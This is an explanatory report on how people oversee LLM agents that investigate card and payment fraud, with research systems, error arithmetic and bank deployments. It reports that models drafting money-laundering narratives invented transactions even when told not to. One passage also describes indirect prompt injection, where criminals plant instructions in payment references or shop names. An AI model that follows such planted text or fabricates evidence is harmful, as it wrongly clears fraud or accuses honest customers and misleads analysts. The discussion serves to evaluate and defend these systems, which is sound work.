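# Human oversight of AI agents that investigate bank and payment fraud

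## How a fraud alert becomes a decision

Payment fraud is taking money from a card or account by deception or without the owner's knowledge. Banks, payment firms and online shops use software to check every payment for fraud, and they employ fraud analysts, or investigators, to look into the payments it flags. Some of these companies now also give part of this casework to investigation agents, which are systems built on a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots). An investigation agent chooses its own queries, gathers evidence on one case and writes a report, often with a verdict. Human oversight means whatever people do to check, complete or overrule the agent's work.

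The number of cases explains much of the interest in automation. Criminals stole £594.9 million through British cards in 2025, in 3.78 million cases averaging £158 each, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. The industry stopped a further £1.33 billion of card fraud.

### One payment, from rule to label

Suppose a woman in Leeds pays for groceries by card at ten past six, and at ten to seven a shop in Singapore asks her bank for £400 on the same account. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes the layers of control for such a request, based on the system that their industrial partner runs. First, the terminal checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit, all within milliseconds. Next come blocking rules, which are short if-then statements that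 investigators write by hand, for example to refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the information that arrives with the request, not the customer's history, so they don't take the Leeds payment into account at this stage. They also have to be very precise, because nobody reviews a payment before a rule blocks it.

The £400 request passes, and the bank authorises it. Software then adds background: the customer's average spending, the number of payments that day and the place of the last purchase. One of the example scoring rules from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applies here. It assigns a fraud score of 0.95 if the previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour earlier. A fraud score is a number that ranks or estimates how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent. A predictive model, trained on past payments labelled "genuine" or "fraudulent",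 also computes a score from many features at once. A high score from either the rules or the model produces an alert, meaning a transaction or account flagged for investigation.

Analysts can check only a few alerts a day, so only the riskiest reach them. An analyst opens the Singapore case, reads the details and the score, and calls the cardholder. If the cardholder has never been to Singapore, the analyst labels the payment fraudulent, blocks the card and checks its other recent payments. If her son is travelling with a second card on the account, the analyst labels the payment genuine and closes the case. Either way, the case now has a final determination, meaning the decision that takes effect for the customer, such as a blocked payment, a refused refund or a closed account.

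Some recent systems instead text the cardholder directly about the riskiest cases, without involving an analyst. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* treats this practice as faster but a possible strain on customers' trust. Huo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Customer Contact Efficiency with Graph Neural Networks*, propose a design in which the bank acts immediately, without asking the customer, when its model classifies a flagged payment as fraud. When the model classifies the payment as genuine, the customer makes the final decision to approve or decline it.

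Instant transfers leave much less time. Brazil's Pix system settles a transfer in seconds, and the paying bank cannot take it back. The bank may first hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system, and lets a transfer go through by default if no analyst reaches its alert in time. With a fixed alert rule and analysts spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired this way. Moving the same hours of work to the busy periods cut the share to 2%. These simulated figures assume about six minutes per case, but they show that a process can include analysts and still have half its alerts decided by default.

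The analyst's label goes back into the system, which typically retrains the model once a day. Labels for payments that analysts don't review arrive later. Some customers dispute a charge, and the bank counts every undisputed payment as genuine after a period such as a month. But the lack of a dispute is weak evidence that a payment was genuine. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (Alashwali, Mysuru Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 150 American victims of card fraud. Half had found the fraud by reading their statements, and only 35% had first heard of it from their bank or card issuer. If a customer overlooks a fraud or an analyst wrongly clears it, it enters the training data as a genuine payment. Because the model also chooses which cases people review, alert systems routinely add a random selection of payments for manual review (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025,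 *FIA Framework*). Without it, a new kind of fraud that scores low could go undetected for a long time.

### The review band

A firm that can hold a payment before accepting it usually sorts payments into three groups by fraud score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online merchant whose model scores each order from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approves orders that score below 500, which are 82.1% of the total, and automatically refuses those above 617, which are 3.2%. People review the orders in between, whose scores are too uncertain for an automatic decision. This review band holds about 14.7% of orders, by subtraction. Hand-written rules also send some orders to people regardless of score, and these orders made up 6.2% of the dataset.

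An analyst at this merchant sees the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the location and type of the device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the order, refuse it or escalate it. Escalation means passing a case from a machine to a person, or from an analyst to a more senior one. Here the senior analyst does further research or contacts the customer, and Amarasinghe and colleagues put the time for this at ten minutes a case. Ordinary decisions took an average of 51 seconds with the score on screen.

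About 15% of the orders in the band are fraudulent, a far higher share than among payments overall, so the band is worth an analyst's time. But most of the people analysts might refuse are honest.

### Counting the mistakes

The merchant's analysts took a test, described in a later section, and their results work out as follows for every 1,000 orders in the band.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
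|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 74 | 76 | 150 |
| Honest | 102 | 748 | 850 |
| Total | 176 | 824 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of all frauds that the process stops, is 49.3% (74 of 150). Precision, the share of refusals that were right, is 42% (74 of 176). The false positive rate, the share of honest orders that the process refuses, is 12% (102 of 850). Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. The process refuses only about one in eight honest orders, but these make up more than half of all refusals because honest orders far outnumber fraudulent ones.

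Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 82.2% here. A program that approved every order would score 85% and stop no fraud. Accuracy becomes more misleading as fraud gets rarer. Huo and colleagues report 99.88% accuracy for their model on a synthetic dataset with 30,000 frauds in 24 million transactions, but a program that called every transaction genuine would score the same.

Whether a review process is useful depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated these costs for the merchant from its data and from conversations with the analysts. On a $100 order, a missed fraud costs $300, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and risks penalties and more fraud. A wrong refusal costs $80, because it carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business. If every order in the table were for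 $100, the analysts' mistakes would cost $30,960, compared with $45,000 for approving everything and $68,000 for refusing everything. The analysts' review is therefore useful, even though approving everything would be more accurate.

Fraud affects customers differently from merchants. Victims of card fraud in Britain almost always get their money back from the bank, according to UK Finance, but they still have to report the fraud and replace the card, and they suffer some distress. In the survey by Alashwali and colleagues, 90.7% of victims ticked at least one psychological effect from a list of sixteen, and the amount lost made no difference. People are more likely to tick something on a long list, so a more cautious figure is the 46% who chose emotional distress in a separate question on indirect losses. The bank doesn't always pay for the refund. Card issuers charged $34 billion of disputed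 transactions back to merchants in 2025, according to *Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026), a study that Mastercard sponsored.

A customer whose payment is wrongly refused gets no refund, because there is no recorded loss. The bank may lose business later. After two or more wrongful refusals, monthly spending on a card falls by 15% on average over the next six months, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2020), an American trade magazine. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of false declines to card issuers at $213 billion for 2025. This consultancy estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. If the customer uses another card, the first bank loses some business but the shop is no worse off. These figures don't cover closed accounts or refused refunds, where a wrong decision can harm an honest customer far more than a failed purchase.

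### Where the agent enters

An investigation agent works on a case between the alert and the analyst's decision. The Fraud Investigation Assistant, which Shuster and colleagues built at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, works in rounds. In the Singapore case, it might first plan to compare the payment's location with locations from the past month. One component writes and runs the code for that query, another interprets the resulting map, and a coordinating component draws a conclusion and determines whether to continue. Each round of plan, query and conclusion is an investigation step, and the system averaged between 5.5 and 7.5 steps per case. At the end it produces a report, and a separate component derives a verdict from it. The verdict is a recommendation, meaning an outcome that the agent proposes and that has no effect until a person or a rule adopts it.

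Shuster and colleagues tested the agent's verdicts on synthetic card data, in samples of 250 frauds and 250 honest payments. On one dataset, the agent caught 246 frauds and raised six false alarms, for a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 98.4%. Precision would be lower where fraud is rarer. With the same recall and the same false positive rate of 2.4%, it would be about 88% in a review band with 15% fraud, and about 4% in a stream with one fraud per thousand payments. The agent is therefore much better suited to selected alerts than to all traffic, and its designers propose using it that way. When they gave it the 1,500 test payments closest to a detection model's threshold, out of about half a million, overall recall rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on the other.

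People often describe these systems as having a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers four jobs that need different information and skills.

Checking the agent's steps means testing whether each query was the right one and ran on the right data, and whether the conclusion follows from the result. If the agent mixed up two time zones, the forty minutes between Leeds and Singapore may actually be nine hours. A checker can find this error only with access to the steps. The Ben-Gurion system writes a full account of every step, then extracts the evidence it rates as most important and gives the analyst that extract.

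Interviewing means getting facts from the customer that the records do not contain, such as that their son has a second card. An interviewer can do this well without having read the agent's code, and even a perfect check of the code would not reveal such facts.

Deciding means making the final determination, including how much doubt to accept and who should bear it. The merchant's prices of $300 and $80 reflect one such choice, but a bank that is about to close someone's only account needs to make a different one.

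Being accountable for the decision means explaining it to the customer, correcting it if it was wrong, and bearing the consequences, some of which are assigned by law. The analyst is seldom solely accountable, since the bank or the merchant pays.

One person can do the first three jobs in a single sitting, and often will in a small fraud team. But the jobs are easily separated. In the design by Huo and colleagues, the customer decides. The senior analyst at the merchant may interview and decide without checking any model's work. When a Pix alert expires, nobody decides, though somebody will still have to answer for the result.

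### When review reduces error

Adding a reviewer sounds as though it could only help. Whether it does depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the agent's recommendations that are wrong. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. Let *f* be the false override rate, the share of the agent's correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly reverses. With two possible outcomes, refuse or approve, the errors left after review are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer made:

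final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an agent errs in 5% of cases (*e*), and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors (*d*) but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct recommendations (*f*). Of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 20 of them, leaving 30. The reviewer also reverses an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct ones. The total is 58.5 errors, so review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. Review reduces errors only if *f* is below *ed*/(1 − *e*), which is about 2.1% here.

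A false override rate of 3% is a fair assumption. Zeimarani and colleagues assume in their simulator that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of honest alerts, and the merchant's analysts refused 12% of honest orders. Neither figure is strictly a false override rate, since no agent had made a recommendation, but both suggest that people who work at speed would find 2.1% hard to achieve.

The limit on the false override rate also falls as agents improve, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions they could wrongly overturn. At the same catch rate, the limit is 10% for an agent that errs in 20% of cases and 0.4% for one that errs in 1%.

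Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking. It lowers both *d* and *f* in the formula. If a reviewer accepts everything, both are zero and the final error rate is the agent's. A reviewer who ignores the recommendation and judges every case independently replaces the agent's error rate with their own, which for the merchant's analysts was 17.8% on the difficult cases in the band. Review produces fewer errors than either the agent or the analyst alone only when the reviewer disagrees more often where the agent is wrong, which requires some information or skill that the agent lacks.

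The formula weights all errors equally, but a missed fraud costs the merchant 3.75 times as much as a wrong refusal of the same size. If the reviewer's correct overrides all stop frauds the agent missed, and the mistaken ones all refuse honest customers, the tolerable false override rate rises from 2.1% to about 7.9%. If the correct overrides mostly approve honest customers the agent had refused, and the mistaken ones let frauds through, the tolerable rate falls to about 0.6%. A single error rate for the agent and analyst together is therefore of little use without knowing which errors it includes and who pays for them.

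One view of how to divide the work is that the agent should gather the evidence and recommend an outcome, while an analyst reviews the report, speaks to the customer and makes the final decision in every case. Another is that the automated system should settle the clear cases by itself and pass only the rest to people. A third is that an analyst's approval does not determine who is responsible, because the bank chose the agent, set the analyst's workload and can change both.

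## The first view: the agent investigates and the analyst decides

On the first view, a person still decides every case, however much of the research an agent has done. Some banks have begun to work roughly this way. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, uses agents to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering, and says they halve the time this takes (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). FIS, which supplies software to banks, is developing an agent for money-laundering cases with the AI company Anthropic. The agent gathers evidence from a bank's systems before an investigator reviews the case, and FIS hopes it will cut investigations from hours to minutes, CFOtech US reports.

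### Why divide the work here

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) cites an industry estimate that false alarms take up about 27% of financial-crime teams' hours. Much of the work on each case is gathering information. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes investigators in money-laundering cases moving between spreadsheets, case-management software and outside databases. People who do this all day can develop what fraud teams call alert fatigue, becoming desensitised and closing a real alert along with the false ones. An agent can check the last alert of a shift as thoroughly as the first.

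Agents can also make investigations more consistent. David Dawson, FNBO's anti-money-laundering officer, says in a case study by Verafin, which supplies the bank's agents, that investigators who gather information by hand start from different points, and that some work less effectively as a result. An agent can leave a fuller record too, because its queries are code that a bank can store and run again a year later, when a customer complains or a lawyer asks how the bank reached its decision.

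Card records show what happened but seldom why. A purchase in a distant city could point to a thief, a holiday or a new job, and often the quickest way to find out is to ask the customer. The best argument for keeping an analyst on every case is that the analyst can do this and learn facts that aren't in the records. The argument is much weaker where analysts approve reports without calling anyone, because somebody who reads only the same records as the agent has little basis for disagreeing with it.

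Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A useless query by the agent wastes a few seconds of computing, but if the bank wrongly closes an account, the customer may be unable to pay the rent. It therefore makes sense to automate the searching first and keep a person responsible for decisions that could harm customers.

All this assumes that the agent's evidence is accurate and that checking it takes less time than gathering it. FNBO's figures don't establish either point. Verafin reports the 50% saving for sanctions alerts and for extra checks on high-risk customers, not for fraud. The saving also applies only to the research. The interview and the decision presumably take as long as before.

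### Inside one investigation

Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues first presented the Fraud Investigation Assistant in *FAA Framework* (June 2025), under the name Fraud Analyst Assistant. It is one of the most detailed published designs for investigating card fraud and has five parts: an orchestrator, a coding agent, a vision agent, a report agent and a detective agent.

The researchers use the example of a purchase 500 miles from the cardholder's home. In one possible investigation of such a purchase, the orchestrator starts with only a transaction number and an instruction to investigate one step at a time. It looks up the payment in the database, displays the details and plans its next step. A distance of 500 miles means little by itself, so the orchestrator might choose to compare it with the cardholder's earlier purchases. The coding agent writes a program to calculate how far from home each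 of these took place. If the program fails, the agent keeps writing new ones until one runs.

The program draws at most one chart per step, and the vision agent describes it. The vision agent's instructions tell it to act as a fraud analyst with over fifteen years' experience and look for trends, anomalies and outliers. If every earlier purchase was within fifty miles of home, the orchestrator will probably find the distance suspicious, but the distance matters much less if the cardholder bought things in the same distant city last summer. Either way, the orchestrator adds the finding to the case and plans another step, perhaps on the amount, the shop or the time of day.

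The orchestrator must stop if, and only if, it finds no new direction to investigate that might change its conclusion. Shuster and colleagues reviewed finished cases and found that about 80% of the steps had supported the decision, while some had led nowhere.

The report agent then writes up the case and cuts its report down to the evidence it rates as most important. The detective agent bases its verdict on this shortened report, which the analyst also receives.

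Shuster and colleagues describe the investigation as complete, but the June 2025 version explicitly leaves client interviews and the formal processing of each case to staff.

### The evidence an analyst does not get

The filter is sensible because six or seven steps produce a lot of evidence, some of it trivial, and an inexperienced investigator can misread a long file. A report that included everything would bring back the fatigue the agent is meant to relieve.

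But the filter also limits what a reviewer can catch, because missing evidence is much harder to notice than a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence shown. Suppose the coding agent finds one purchase in the distant city from three years ago, and the report agent leaves it out as minor. An analyst who saw it might ask the customer whether they have family there. Without it, the report describes a cardholder who never travels, and nothing in it would prompt the analyst to ask.

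The analyst and the detective agent also work from the same extract. If the report agent omits the decisive fact, both are likely to make the same mistake, so the analyst's agreement adds little assurance. The interview offers some protection, because the cardholder may mention the family unprompted.

The June 2025 version shows the user each step as the orchestrator finishes it, so a determined analyst could follow the whole investigation. Doing this for every case would use up much of the time the agent saves.

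### Five hundred synthetic payments

Shuster and colleagues drew balanced test samples of 500 payments each from two synthetic datasets, Sparkov and CCTD. They scored the detective agent's verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. The agent scored 0.98 on Sparkov and 0.99 on CCTD, where it caught 248 of the 250 frauds and raised three false alarms.

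Most of this score seems to come from the investigation, which gives the model access to the cardholder's history. To check whether GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used, had memorised the data, the researchers also showed it 50 Sparkov payments without letting it investigate. It classified 29 correctly, little better than chance, and missed 19 of the 25 frauds. The sample is small, but the model did far better when it could investigate.

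The score still isn't evidence that the agent detects fraud better than ordinary software. On CCTD, a conventional model trained by another team had an F1 of 0.998. On Sparkov, the agent beat the best published result that Shuster and colleagues cite, 0.88. But half of the agent's test cases were frauds, which raises precision, so the comparison is fair only if the earlier models were tested on equally balanced samples.

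It is also unclear which model produced these scores. The June 2025 version names GPT-4o and the current version names GPT-5 mini, but both give the same figures for the 500 cases. Two different models would be unlikely to make exactly the same number of each kind of error. Both models are now well behind the best available, so an agent built today would probably make fewer mistakes.

No fraud analyst took part. The researchers had language models rate the quality of each item of evidence on a five-point scale. In the current version the graders are Claude and Gemini, and Shuster and colleagues explain that they had no domain expert in-house. In the June 2025 version, the models rated every item as relevant and logically consistent with the rest of the report, about 72% as affecting the level of suspicion, and between 65% and 76% as adding something new.

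These ratings are weak evidence of whether an analyst would be well served. The graders read the full account, not the extract that analysts receive, so the filter wasn't tested. They also rated whether the evidence was coherent, not whether it was true. If the coding agent mixes up two time zones, every later step can build on the mistake and the report will still be coherent. In Sharma's test of a different investigation agent, each wrong verdict came with a coherent rationale.

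### From a balanced test to a real queue

No fraud team has a queue in which half the payments are frauds, and precision falls as fraud gets rarer. To see how fast, let *p* be the share of payments that are fraudulent, *r* the agent's recall and *q* its false positive rate. Then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

On Sparkov, *r* was 0.984 and *q* was 0.024 (six false alarms on 250 honest payments). The table applies these rates to 10,000 payments at three levels of fraud: those of the balanced test, a review band like the online merchant's, and the whole Sparkov dataset, in which 9,651 of about 1.85 million payments are fraudulent.

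| Share of fraud | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,920 | 120 | 98% |
| 15% | 1,476 | 204 | 88% |
| 0.52% | 51 | 239 | 18% |

The agent is equally good in all three rows, and only the mix of payments changes. At Sparkov's natural rate of fraud, more than four in five of the people it accused would be innocent.

Six false alarms are also too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. Given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 5.1%, which would put precision in the review band between 77% and 94%.

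In the band, the agent would recommend refusing 1,680 of the 10,000 payments. About one in eight of those refusals would be wrong, so an analyst who called the customers would find a mistake fairly often. The agent would recommend approving the other 8,320 payments, of which only 24 would be frauds. An analyst who read every report would therefore read almost 350 approvals for each fraud the agent had missed. At 51 seconds per report, the time the merchant's analysts took over an ordinary decision, that is about five hours of reading for each missed fraud, even if the analyst never overlooked any.

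Based on these figures, the first view looks wasteful for approvals, and an analyst would find it hard to improve on the agent's recommendations. The agent's overall error rate in the band would be about 2.3%. An analyst who caught 40% of its errors would have to wrongly override fewer than about 0.9% of its correct recommendations, or review would add more mistakes than it removed.

However, the calculation almost certainly overstates the agent's performance. A review band contains the payments that a model found hard to classify, and honest payments in the band look more like fraud than those in a balanced sample do. If the agent does worse on these payments, it makes more errors for an analyst to catch, and having an analyst on every case becomes more useful.

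### The borderline test

One experiment by Shuster and colleagues does bear on hard cases. It used the 1,500 payments, out of about half a million, that were closest to a detection model's threshold. Recall improved, and F1 rose by 8.7% to 8.8%.

This is better evidence than the balanced test because it more closely resembles the job an agent would have. The selection also makes the agent practical to run. On Sparkov, the vision agent used an average of about 205,000 input tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads) per investigation. At that rate, investigating half a million payments would take about 100 billion tokens, compared with about 300 million for the 1,500 selected.

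Still, the researchers used the agent's verdict as the final label. No analyst read the reports, and nobody called a cardholder. The experiment measured an agent deciding alone, which the first view rules out. It suggests that the agent's recommendations contain useful information about borderline payments, but it didn't test whether analysts would use that information well. The gain also doesn't hold for every agent, since Sharma's agent was less accurate on its own set of uncertain cases than the simple threshold it was supposed to improve on.

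### Drafts for investigators to finish

Money-laundering work, unlike the Ben-Gurion tests, has investigators who read what the agent wrote. American banks have to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the financial-crime bureau of the US Treasury, within 30 days of detecting activity such as fraud or laundering. The hardest part is the narrative, which explains who did what, when, where and how. FinCEN estimates that the final stages of a report take between 25 minutes and more than five hours.

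Naik and colleagues first gave the case data to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asked for a narrative. The models handled simple cases reasonably well, but when cases had several suspects and long transaction histories, they invented transactions and conversations, even when the instructions forbade them to add anything. Investigators then had to check and correct the drafts, which cancelled out the time saved. Newer models may well invent less, but the result shows that dividing the work as the first view proposes doesn't save any effort if a person has to verify every sentence the agent writes.

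Co-Investigator AI splits the job into smaller pieces. Software first masks personal details so that no outside model receives them. Conventional classifiers estimate what kind of crime the case involves, and a planning agent then activates specialist agents, such as those for unusual locations or disputed charges. Another agent drafts the narrative. A checking agent compares the draft's amounts, dates and names with the original data and alerts the investigator to mismatches.

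The investigator then edits the draft. Naik and colleagues rejected an "approve-and-go" design, in which a person would only confirm a finished text. This is a strength because investigators must at least read a draft to complete it, but could approve a finished text without reading it.

Six experienced investigators at a large financial technology company assessed the drafts. Naik and colleagues conclude that the drafts were 70% complete on average and saved investigators around 61% of their time. These percentages are the investigators' average ratings, 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 out of 5 for efficiency, divided by five. The scale starts at one, so the lowest possible rating would have appeared as a 20% time saving. The efficiency score is roughly the middle of the scale, which suggests that the investigators found the drafts moderately helpful but doesn't show how much time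 the drafts saved.

### Narratives about suspected money mules

A money mule is a person who receives the proceeds of fraud in their bank account and passes them on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses to write a short summary of the evidence against each suspected mule. Every week a conventional classifier scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, of which the bank's three analysts can investigate about 100. For the highest-scoring cases, a separate calculation identifies the ten features that contributed most to the score, such as a sudden rise in incoming payments. A language model turns these into a few sentences of plain English for the analysts, who investigate and decide.

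The language model here isn't a full investigation agent, because it only explains what the classifier found and doesn't choose any queries. But the system divides the work as the first view recommends, and unlike the Ben-Gurion system, it has run on real customers.

In its first month the system produced 302 alerts, and analysts confirmed 89% of them as mules. The bank's older rules produced 211 alerts a month, of which analysts confirmed 61%. The number of confirmed mules therefore more than doubled, from about 129 a month to about 269. Most of the increase is probably due to the classifier, which selects the alerts before the language model writes anything. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare analysts who had the narratives with analysts who didn't.

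The 89% success rate is also hard to interpret, because an alert counts as a success when an analyst confirms it, and the analyst has just read a summary of reasons to think the customer is a mule. The language model is told to look for suspicious patterns or red flags that explain the score, but not for innocent explanations. If these summaries persuade analysts to confirm doubtful cases, the success rate rises and those cases return to the training data as proven mules. There's no evidence that this happened at OCBC, but we couldn't tell from the reported figures if it had. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries may influence analysts' judgement.

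Two published narratives show how hard such texts are to check. One treats a high total value of recent transactions as a sign of a mule, and the other treats a low total as one. Either can be reasonable in context, but a reader who gets only the conclusion can't tell whether it is. The first narrative also states that the customer "has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and treats this as a possible sign that an established account is being misused. The 32 years may simply be the customer's age, because the classifier's most influential feature is days since birth. The analyst still confirmed the alert, quite possibly for good reasons of their own.

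In a more formal test, evaluators scored narratives on 20 alerts without knowing which of three language models had written them. The model that OCBC chose averaged 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. Typical errors across the three models included overstating a feature's importance, sometimes tenfold, and misreading the ratio of money in to money out. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test did not measure how convincing a narrative sounds when the classifier wrongly flags an honest customer.

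The analysts liked the narratives, which they said took less effort to read than the bank's previous charts and drew attention to warning signs they didn't normally monitor. They also began to observe some low-value alerts for a few weeks instead of dismissing them, because the accounts involved often turned bad within that time. This feedback is credible as a description of how the work felt, but it doesn't measure whether decisions improved.

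### Approving a rule instead of a case

The same division of labour can apply to the rules that block payments. In April 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud in payments data, assesses how serious they are and proposes detection rules to intercept them (CommBank, 2026). The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules.

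Reviewing a rule has some advantages over reviewing a case. A rule is short and explicit, and the team can test it on last month's payments and count how many frauds and how many honest purchases it would have stopped. An analyst can't test a single verdict this way, because they have only one customer and one report. There are also far fewer rules than cases to review, so people can spend more time on each.

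A mistake in a rule can affect many more payments, though. CommBank processes more than 20 million payments on an average day. A rule that applied to all of them and wrongly stopped one in 10,000 would stop about 2,000 honest payments a day. A person has approved the rule, but no analyst has considered the case of the customer whose card is declined at the till.

CommBank says its fraud losses fell by over 20% between the first halves of its 2025 and 2026 financial years. It partly credits its detection technology, but doesn't say how much the agent contributed. The most useful figure for judging the review would be the share of proposed rules that the team rejects or rewrites, although a very low share could mean either that the agent is excellent or that the team has stopped checking. The bank hasn't published this figure.

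### What the published evidence leaves out

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviews 49 sources on language models in this kind of work, 18 of them about fraud, scams, phishing and investigation. None of the 18 clearly reports how long one decision takes or what it costs in dollars. None reports calibration, meaning whether a system that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. A bank needs these numbers to decide which cases to give to an agent and how many analysts to keep.

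Gabani proposes five questions that any such system should answer before a firm relies on it:

- How quickly must it respond, and on what share of cases will the language model run?
- What does each decision cost, and is the benefit worth it?
- Which outputs trigger an automatic action, and which go to a person?
- Does the evidence support the written explanations, and can tests detect invented ones?
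- What happens when somebody tries to manipulate it?

The Ben-Gurion system does fairly well on the quality of its evidence. Shuster and colleagues report its token use, from which a bank could estimate a price, but they don't cover response time, calibration, a threshold for action or resistance to attack. Zhang and colleagues, whose work appeared after Gabani stopped adding to the main collection in May 2026, report 5.7 seconds per narrative and show that the classifier's scores are well calibrated in the range where it raises alerts. This calibration result doesn't cover anything the language model writes.

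The risk of criminals manipulating the agent deserves more attention than it has had. Criminals can write some of the text in case files, such as payment references, emails and the names of fake shops. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, they hide instructions in this text, hoping the model will follow them. Gabani cites a large public competition in which such attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

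Shuster and colleagues discovered by accident how much stray text can matter. Most merchant names in the Sparkov data happened to include the word "fraud", and the model classified every payment as fraudulent until the researchers removed it. A criminal would want text that makes the model classify fraudulent payments as legitimate, and an analyst who reads only the filtered report might never see that text.

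The largest gap in the evidence concerns the analyst. Gabani counts three of the 18 fraud sources as having human or user-facing evidence, including the set of 500 Ben-Gurion investigations. Language models graded those investigations, so it is unclear why Gabani includes them. The other two sources are a comparison with reviewers in telecoms fraud and an experiment in which 750 people saw warnings about phishing emails. Neither involves a fraud analyst reading an agent's report on a card payment.

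The survey has limits. Gabani coded the sources alone, and in the last update searched specifically for deployed moderation systems but not for deployed fraud systems. Banks may also have much better data than they publish, because details of how a fraud team works would help criminals. Even so, a bank considering the first view today would find little public evidence on whether it would improve its analysts' decisions.

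Gabani recommends a controlled study of whether case summaries from a language model make reviewers more accurate and faster, how often reviewers disagree, and how much they rely on the summaries when they shouldn't. If the cases had known outcomes and included some wrong recommendations, the study could also measure the catch rate and the false override rate directly.

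## The second view: analysts see only the cases the machine cannot settle

On the second view, software should approve or refuse the clear cases by itself and pass only the rest to people. Every bank already practises this selective review to some degree because fraud is so rare. At Monzo, a British app-based bank, about one transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent, according to its *Build a reactive fraud prevention platform*. An analyst who spent 51 seconds on each transaction, as the online merchant's analysts did on an ordinary order, would work about 142 hours for every fraudulent one. Since people can't review every transaction, the two views differ only over what happens after an alert.

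Under the first view, analysts could spend much of their scarce time reading correct approvals. The earlier estimate for the Ben-Gurion agent was almost 350 of these for each missed fraud. Analysts could instead spend those hours on customers who need to talk to somebody. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes the same problem in money-laundering work, where analysts spend much of their effort on routine alerts while riskier ones wait in the same queue.

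Delay also harms honest customers. When Monzo's investigators had to read every explanation customers sent in, customers sometimes waited hours, possibly in the middle of a large purchase. In the Pix simulation, about half of the alerts expired before anyone reached them. A shorter queue could therefore protect more people, even though analysts would see fewer cases.

Selective review may also make better use of people's judgement. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) cites earlier findings that people rely too much on an AI system's second opinion when it is wrong, and that a person and a machine together rarely do better than the better of the two alone. It proposes that either the machine or the person decide each case. If analysts receive unsettled cases without a recommendation, they cannot defer to a wrong one.

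All of this depends on the software knowing which cases it can't settle.

### How Monzo's agent handles a payment

In authorised fraud, a criminal persuades customers to send the money themselves. British losses from it rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to UK Finance figures in The Paypers' *Starling Bank adds AI agent to detect romance and investment fraud*. This fraud is hard to detect from payment records because the real customer makes the payment on their own phone, so it helps to know what the customer believes about the payment.

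Monzo's Fraud Prevent agent collects this information before the payment goes through. The bank's undated post *Combining generative AI and predictive modelling to fight financial crime* describes the process. Suppose a customer is sending £3,000 to a new recipient for a used car. Several predictive models first give calibrated probabilities that the payment is fraudulent, and the bank combines them into an overall risk.

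If the risk is high, the app interrupts the payment and asks the customer to complete a short questionnaire. The customer can add evidence, such as an invoice, a screenshot of a chat or a voice note. A language model reads all this alongside what the bank knows about the customer and the recipient. It rates the material on fixed criteria, including whether the story holds together, whether the evidence is relevant and what important information is missing. In the car example, it might find the story coherent but the invoice irrelevant because it names a different seller.

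These ratings go into a second predictive model, which calculates its own probability of fraud. Another step combines this probability with the original one. The bank uses the result to decide whether to release the payment or pass it to a human investigator.

Monzo uses the language model to turn words and pictures into inputs for models trained on past frauds, not to decide whether the payment is fraud. In Monzo's experience, language models can sort cases into low, medium and high risk in a way that roughly matches the outcomes, but they are weak at giving accurate probabilities. Models trained on past frauds are better at this.

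Monzo reports that the agent has increased the authorised fraud it prevents by over 20%, in both number and value, and that the whole process takes under 10 seconds. It also says that fewer legitimate payments now go to its reviewers, but doesn't say how many fewer, what period it compared or how many fraudulent payments the agent released. The improvement is plausible because software can now use information that previously had to wait for an investigator. But a criminal on the phone can tell the victim what to write or supply a fake invoice. Monzo withholds further details of the system because fraudsters would use them.

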